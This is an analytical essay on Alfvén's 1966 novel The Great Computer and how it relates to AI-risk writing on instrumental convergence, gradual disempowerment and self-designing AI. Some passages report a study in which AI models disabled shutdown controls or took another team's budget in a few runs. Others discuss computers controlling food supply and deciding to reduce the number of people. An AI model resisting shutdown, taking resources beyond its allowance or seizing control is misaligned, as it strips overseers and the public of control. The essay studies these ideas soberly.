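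There is no obvious reason why a computer should inherit a primate's taste for dominance, but the narrator's evidence that computers have no lust for power is poor. Scientists in the story have not yet found the brain circuits that produce it, so they can hardly be sure that computers lack them. The computers also could not always count on electricity. They lost it in the Great Disaster, and many of them rusted.

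A computer might also seek power without any lust for it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means. An agent can do more towards its goal if it keeps running and gathers resources, so it has a reason to do both. Bostrom rejected the idea that a machine with no rivals might stop at modest resources, as Alfvén's computers do, because it could always use more for backups and defences. A computer whose job is to keep society stable would therefore have a reason to protect its power supply and to stop people from interfering with it.

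Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, questioned how much of this follows if nobody knows the machine's goals. Gallow used decision theory to work out what Sia, an imagined agent with randomly drawn desires, would probably do. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. In longer or more complicated decisions, she tends to favour acts with more certain results, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. Gallow found no general tendency towards survival or resources. Sia might even prefer Russian roulette to a safe option if the safe option ended the game and each round she survived gave her another choice. Gallow also noted that a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with most goals, but few people devote their lives to getting it.

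This weakens the general argument more than it helps the narrator. People built Alfvén's computers to keep society running, so their goals are not random, and they cannot pursue them when switched off. They also give up nothing to gain power, because people have already handed it to them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. It may be of little use in predicting the behavior of an agent surrounded by powerful rivals, but more useful for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, as the supercomputers have.

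Thorstad (2026) raises a harder objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the law matter too. Catastrophe follows only if an AI cares so little about people that it would accept their complete loss of power to achieve its goals. AI models do occasionally show power-seeking tendencies in practice. When Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computer tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, the models took shortcuts such as disabling shutdown controls or taking another team's budget in about 5% of runs. Two of the ten models accounted for most of these cases.

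The argument from evolution also becomes weaker once computers build themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) explains that when AI systems design their successors, later systems will partly reflect which earlier ones propagated best. People can influence this as long as they decide which systems get computing power, but nobody has that control over Alfvén's supercomputers. If one design were slightly better at securing ore and electricity, it would leave more copies. The narrator welcomes a second origin of life without asking whether evolution might produce the same vices again.

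### Can society afford people?

In the narrator's present, computers no longer need people. The narrator says people live "like parasites" on the computers, because huge factories run only to keep people fed and comfortable, and computers could easily do the little work people still do. Many supercomputers now spend most of their time working out what to do about this, and may announce their conclusion in the distant future or in the next few microseconds. The narrator expects them to reduce the number of people but not to abolish humans altogether, and discusses the likely considerations quite cheerfully.

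When engines replaced horses, people kept a fraction of the old number, and the narrator trusts computers to be at least as considerate toward people. But people kept horses partly because they enjoyed riding them. The narrator also says that computers have a strong sense of tradition, although a few pages earlier the narrator explained that they require only electricity and maintenance.

People might also be worth keeping as insurance, because they restarted civilization once and could do it again. In money terms, the insurance is worth the chance of another collapse, times the loss if nobody restarted the computers, times the chance that the remaining people could restart them. Computers should keep people if this is more than people cost. The narrator thinks the risk of collapse may now be negligible, but experts before the Great Disaster also thought they had it under control. It is also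 doubtful that people could restart the computers, since they again get everything by pressing a button. For the insurance to work, the computers would have to make sure that some people could still garden, fish and repair a generator.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a similar bargain mathematically. In the model, AI systems that share the same technology can all fail together, and people then choose which to restore. Helping people uses resources, so the systems that do it multiply more slowly in normal times. But they recover better after a failure, and natural selection can therefore favour them. This happens only if people can tell which systems helped them, and it stops once AI is good enough at restoring itself, even if people judge perfectly. AI that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive the model's human population to zero, because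 it declines along with the people it depends on.

Lo and Zhao's model does not predict Alfvén's ending, because its systems spread or die out, while his computers calculate what to do. But it does show that when the survivors automated repair and reproduction to make themselves safe, they removed the computers' best practical reason for keeping people.

Computers might instead see people as a danger. The narrator considers this a minor point because a revolt could not succeed. Production would stop automatically, the computers control communications, and people are very grateful and think too slowly to achieve anything important. The narrator is only guessing at what the supercomputers are considering, but states their control over production as a fact. Machines that supposedly have no interest in power can cut off everyone's food, and the narrator finds it natural for them to assess people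 as a threat. This is roughly what one would expect from Bostrom's argument.

The narrator considers cost last and thinks it must count for a great deal. The society is the richest in history, but the narrator argues that wealth is no excuse for waste, so the society has to ask whether it "can afford mankind". This reasoning treats people as an expense of the economy, although the economy began as a way to provide for people. The narrator still looks forward to a higher standard of living and greater happiness than ever before, but doesn't say whose. The book ends with the fairy-tale line "We shall all live happily ever after."

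## How the book has been read, staged and linked to AI risk

The Great Computer was an immediate success in Sweden. Lundh quotes one critic who compared its style to a corporation's annual report, which was presumably the effect Alfvén wanted. In the United States, Harvey Gardner reviewed it for the New York Times in 1968, and the paper's Sweden expert, Werner Wiskari, wrote to tell him who Johannesson was. The science fiction writer Judith Merril reviewed the book in the June 1968 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*.

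The back cover of the 1969 American paperback advertised a war between people and computers that isn't in the novel, evidently because the publisher thought a story about powerful machines needed one. It raised the possibility that the computers had plotted the breakdown, and it promised a "nightmare battle" between the last humans and the Big Computer. In the novel, the narrator thinks a revolt would be foolish. A reviewer at the blog Schlock Value rightly complained that the publisher had described an entirely different book.

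Ilshammar's *When Computers Became Dangerous* describes how Swedes saw the computer as a harmless engineering tool in the early 1960s and as a symbol of large-scale technology by the end of the decade. The controversy peaked in 1970, mainly over privacy, and led to the world's first data act. Such a law can limit who keeps records on whom, but it can do little about Alfvén's main subject, people giving up decisions because they are glad to be rid of them. Left-wing critics at the time argued that computers strengthened the state and big business, above all IBM. This concern is missing from the novel, where computers spread through the whole economy and nobody seems to own them.

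In Germany, the computer scientist and politician Klaus Brunnstein used the book in 1973 to start a public discussion about the future role of computers. He later strongly influenced German data privacy and computer security law. It is unclear how much the novel contributed to that influence, but his is the best-documented political use of the book.

### Two operas

The composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl read the book in hospital after a heart attack and wrote to Alfvén soon after he got home. Blomdahl had had a great success in 1959 with *Aniara*, an opera set on a spaceship. Alfvén doubted that anyone could put the future on a stage, but agreed to an opera on condition that he and his daughter Inger wrote the libretto. The Royal Opera in Stockholm commissioned the work in May 1967.

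According to Lundh, Blomdahl and Alfvén held a press conference that September, though they had no music to present. Blomdahl said he would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer. He wanted cosmic radiation to help control the tape recorders, so that every performance would sound different, and he planned to illustrate stress with the heartbeats of cardiac patients, including his own. He gathered material over the following months while he waited for a new electronic studio. In the summer of 1968 he told Alfvén that he was ready to start composing. He had a second heart attack that evening and died. The correct date is Friday 14 June. Lundh gives it as Friday 14 July, but 14 July was a Sunday that year.

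Alfvén described the abandoned opera in an afterword to a later edition. Leif Handberg, who runs the underground hall at KTH that once held Sweden's first nuclear reactor, told Andersson that he learned of the opera from this afterword. He commissioned a new one from the composer Carl Unander-Scharin and the choreographer Åsa Unander-Scharin. *The Tale of the Great Computing Machine* opened in the hall on 1 December 2022. KTH's *Opera in Reactor Hall a great success* (2023) reports seventeen sold-out performances and good reviews in all the major Swedish newspapers. KTH co-produced the opera, and one of its communications staff called it "very beneficial" for the university's brand. KTH's *The Tale* announces that the opera will return to the hall on 17 September 2027, in the university's bicentenary year.

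The book has no characters apart from its narrator, so the makers had to invent some for the stage. Four of the five human roles are named after atmospheric gases, and the fifth is called Carbon. The narrator becomes Computa, a recorded contralto voice that comes from different parts of the hall. Computa is a machine, whereas Alfvén had left open whether the narrator was one.

The opera makes a larger change to the story, according to KTH's (2022) plot summary. In the opera, people grow increasingly annoyed by Computa's superiority until the day of the catastrophe. In the novel, they are delighted with their computers until the lights go out, and they are grateful again afterwards. The added friction makes better theatre, but it also gives the audience a warning that Alfvén's characters never get. The staging is closer to the book at the end, when two industrial robots play the instruments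 that the human musicians played at the beginning.

### Satire or forecast?

Lundh reads the book as neither for nor against technology, and as both utopian and dystopian. The text supports this reading, since the computers do end war and hunger, and the people they replace are mostly fools. The least ironic passage describes the earth after the Great Disaster, when most of humanity is dying. Lakes clear, grass and red poppies cover the ruined cities, and with the electric lights gone "the stars came out". Alfvén's narrator calls the collapse a liberation for nature and says that man had been "more devastating than locusts". Because the passage's beauty depends on people being gone, it is hard to read the book simply as a defence of people against machines.

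The Schlock Value reviewer reaches a similar view by different reasoning, concluding that the book is about people, and that they use computers to keep doing what they already did. That fits the automatic voter, which only speeds up the habit of voting with one's party, but it fits the health factories less well, because processing people on a conveyor belt was new.

Other readers have treated the book mainly as a forecast. Handberg calls it "pretty spot on" about smartphones and AI. Its predictions about gadgets have held up well. In the story, people hold meetings by video from home, order goods on a screen and wear devices on their wrists that measure their pulse. Some of these ideas were already familiar, since AT&T had shown a video telephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. The prediction about translation was bolder. The narrator describes two people talking across the world,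 each in their own language or even in a private dialect, with computers translating almost instantly. In November 1966, at about the time the book came out, an American committee known as ALPAC reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. Funding for the field collapsed, and Alfvén's prediction took about half a century to come true.

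Alfvén was wrong about cities emptying. People can now work and shop from home, yet more than half of the world's population lives in urban areas, compared with about a third in 1966.

Mathematics has developed more as the book describes. The narrator says that mathematicians at first set problems for computers to solve, and that the computers took the lead only gradually. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, but people still chose most of the questions.

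The most interesting mismatch is that AI is starting to take over the work of improving AI early, while Alfvén put that step last. His computers run the whole world before they can build or even repair one another without human help, which they learn to do only after the Great Disaster. In 2026, AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and carries out a growing part of their research, while people still run governments, courts and most firms. But Alfvén's supercomputers dig their own ore and build their own hardware, whereas real AI systems depend on mines, chip factories and power stations that need a great many people.

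This dependence also appears in the story, where computer maintenance and programming absorb nearly everyone who loses a job. The historian Johan Fredrikzon has a modern version of the idea. His KTH profile, *Johan Fredrikzon* (updated autumn 2026), describes his work on the "human as medium", in which people increasingly serve as links between machines and supply the care and labour that keep the machines working.

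### The case for a pioneer of existential risk

The strongest claims for the book come from the 2024 Manifund proposal for $20,000 towards a new English edition. It presents the novel as a pioneering work on existential risk from superintelligence, meaning the risk that machines far cleverer than people could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The page does not name the applicant, who was almost certainly Fredrikzon. The applicant worked in the same KTH division, had the same training in computer science and the history of ideas, and was at Stanford at the same time. The applicant also mentions making a podcast about the book in 2013, and KTH's list of Fredrikzon's work includes an item from that year with the novel's Swedish title.

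In November 2024 the applicant added that Stanford University Press had expressed interest. There is no sign that this led to anything. Fredrikzon's KTH profile lists several forthcoming books, but no edition of Alfvén.

According to the proposal, the danger in the novel comes from a collapse of bureaucratic machinery. This puts the existential catastrophe in the wrong place. The Great Disaster kills most people, but the survivors rebuild within a few generations at most, and the narrator says the rebuilding goes more smoothly than the original building did. A catastrophe from which humanity recovers is not existential by the usual definition. The ending fits that definition much better, because people have permanently lost any say in whether they continue to exist, even though everyone is comfortable and nobody is dying.

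The proposal also calls the book the first work its author knows of about existential risk from superintelligence through a breakdown of governance, and one of the first in which a single machine intelligence runs all of society. Much of this predates the book. In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler described a country that had destroyed its modern machines because a scholar persuaded people that machines were evolving and would supplant them. The scholar argues that machines already reproduce, with people helping them as bees help clover. He also estimates that if every machine and the knowledge of how to make them vanished at once, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. Butler had published the basic idea in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Like Alfvén's narrator, he used horses as a comparison, suggesting that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to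 people.

The proposal acknowledges Butler as a predecessor on self-reproducing machines but does not mention E. M. Forster, whose story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is even closer to the first half of *The Great Computer*. Forster's people live alone in underground rooms, where they press buttons for food, music and company and lecture to one another over screens. One machine supplies everything, and nobody understands the whole of it. Small faults appear, and people get used to them. Then the machine's repair apparatus breaks down, everything stops and the inhabitants die. Forster's story also has survivors, exiles who live on the surface without the machine.

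Alfvén's computer shows no clear sign of thinking, so it is not a superintelligence. Isaac Asimov had already written about superintelligent machines in *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), in which four great computers manage the world economy for the good of humanity and quietly arrange for people who oppose them to lose influence. The story's chief expert on robots realizes that people no longer control their future, and she is content with that.

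Forster had already written about the collapse and Asimov about the benevolent rule of computers, so any claim to priority for Alfvén rests on how he combined them. He concentrated on a stage they largely skipped, the committees, reforms and votes through which people hand over control, and he may well have been the first to do so in such detail. Despite the title, "singular machine intelligence" describes the book poorly, because the narrator nearly always writes about computers in the plural and one theory of the Great Disaster depends on their fighting one another.

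### Is there an intelligence explosion?

According to the proposal, the novel depicts a creeping version of the intelligence explosion described by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good presented the idea at a conference in Los Angeles in 1962 and published it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one, and people would soon be far behind.

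Good's argument depends on each generation of machines designing a cleverer one. Alfvén's supercomputers instead build others of the same type, so they multiply without becoming cleverer. If each one builds one more in a given period, a single supercomputer becomes two after the first period, four after the second and 1,024 after the tenth.

The computers do improve during the story, but mostly by gaining circuits copied from the brain and by being linked together. Linking could have led to an intelligence explosion, since a hundred supercomputers joined into one unit ought to be even cleverer, but the narrator never suggests this.

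Other passages support the proposal better. An early computer that learns a board game remembers its losing moves and eventually beats the person who taught it the rules. Later, when computers begin to draw up their own plans for industry, the narrator remarks that managers' ideas no longer limit the rate of progress. Machines drive this acceleration, and there is a promise of "even swifter evolution" on the last page. But this is progress in society and industry, and the narrator does not describe computers repeatedly designing cleverer computers. Alfvén depicts machines that reproduce themselves and a gradual speeding up, though Good's explosion could still follow after the book ends.

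### Gradual disempowerment

A closer match to the story is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, institutions have less reason to attend to what people want. Votes and consumer choices still exist, but they have less effect. Anyone who holds back from using AI falls behind competitors, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist in the others. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possible end of this process, a permanent loss of human influence, an existential catastrophe.

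Nearly every part of this argument has a counterpart in The Great Computer. Sellers must install computers because buyers have them, the Complete Freedom Democracy keeps the vote but takes away its influence, and the phrase "organized out" describes the paper's central process. In both accounts, the machines can do exactly what people ask at every step and the outcome can still be bad for them, so making each machine obedient would not be enough.

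The novel and the paper disagree about what happens to people who are no longer useful. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to drift away from human interests as they depend less on people. In the novel, computers go on feeding and entertaining people in luxury long after people have stopped contributing anything, and the cost comes up only on the last pages. Alfvén could delay it because his computers form one planned economy with no competitors, whereas a firm that supported many idle people would lose business to one that did not. If the paper is right about competition, the comfortable period in the middle of Alfvén's story is the part least likely to come true.

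The novel also depicts a danger that is not central to the paper. Most deaths in the novel happen because a system stops working, while the paper is mainly concerned with systems that work very well for purposes other than human ones. Spare generators and people who can farm would have saved lives in the Great Disaster, but they would not restore influence to voters who had lost it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, which nobody in the novel thinks of doing, and strengthening it before it is gone.

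Alfvén does not appear to be among the sources the paper cites.

### Who reads it now

That absence is typical of writing on AI safety, where Good's paper is a standard reference and The Great Computer is not. Evidence that the book mattered to the field would have strengthened the Manifund proposal, but the proposal calls it "largely forgotten" outside Scandinavia and names no AI safety researcher who has used it. Alfvén and current writers on AI risk seem to have reached similar conclusions separately.

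KTH nevertheless calls the book "a cult classic in Silicon Valley". The phrase comes from Handberg, who used it in 2022 while promoting the opera, and KTH has repeated it as its own claim without naming any readers. The claim is hard to reconcile with the proposal, whose author was at Stanford, in Silicon Valley, trying to bring the book back into circulation.

The book has some distinguished admirers elsewhere. Billy Klüver, an engineer at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey who worked with artists such as Andy Warhol, loved it and owned a copy inscribed to him by Alfvén, his former professor. A computing anthology, *Inside Information*, reprinted part of the book, according to Author Wars' *The Tale of the Big Computer (excerpt)*. The most prominent admirer is the historian George Dyson. In *Turing's Cathedral*, a history of early computing at Princeton, Dyson (2012) named a chapter after the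 American edition and treated the personal computer as Alfvén's teletotal and the iPhone as his minitotal. At least one reader found the novel through Dyson's book, according to a comment under the Schlock Value review.

Dyson had good reason to like the book, because it resembles his own account of how computing began. He thinks it is no coincidence that the computer and the atomic bomb appeared at the same time, and he divides the history of computing into an Old Testament, whose prophets supplied the logic, and a New Testament, whose prophets built the machines. Alfvén's narrator also sets the first computer against a mushroom cloud, and takes the biblical comparison further. Some people say that the laboratory was a converted stable, wise men in white coats stand around the machine, its lights flash like stars, and the years that follow are A.D., After Data. This baffled the Schlock Value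 reviewer, because nothing else in the book suggested that the computers had a religion. But the people are the ones who worship, and a society that reveres its computers is unlikely to ask to make its own decisions again.
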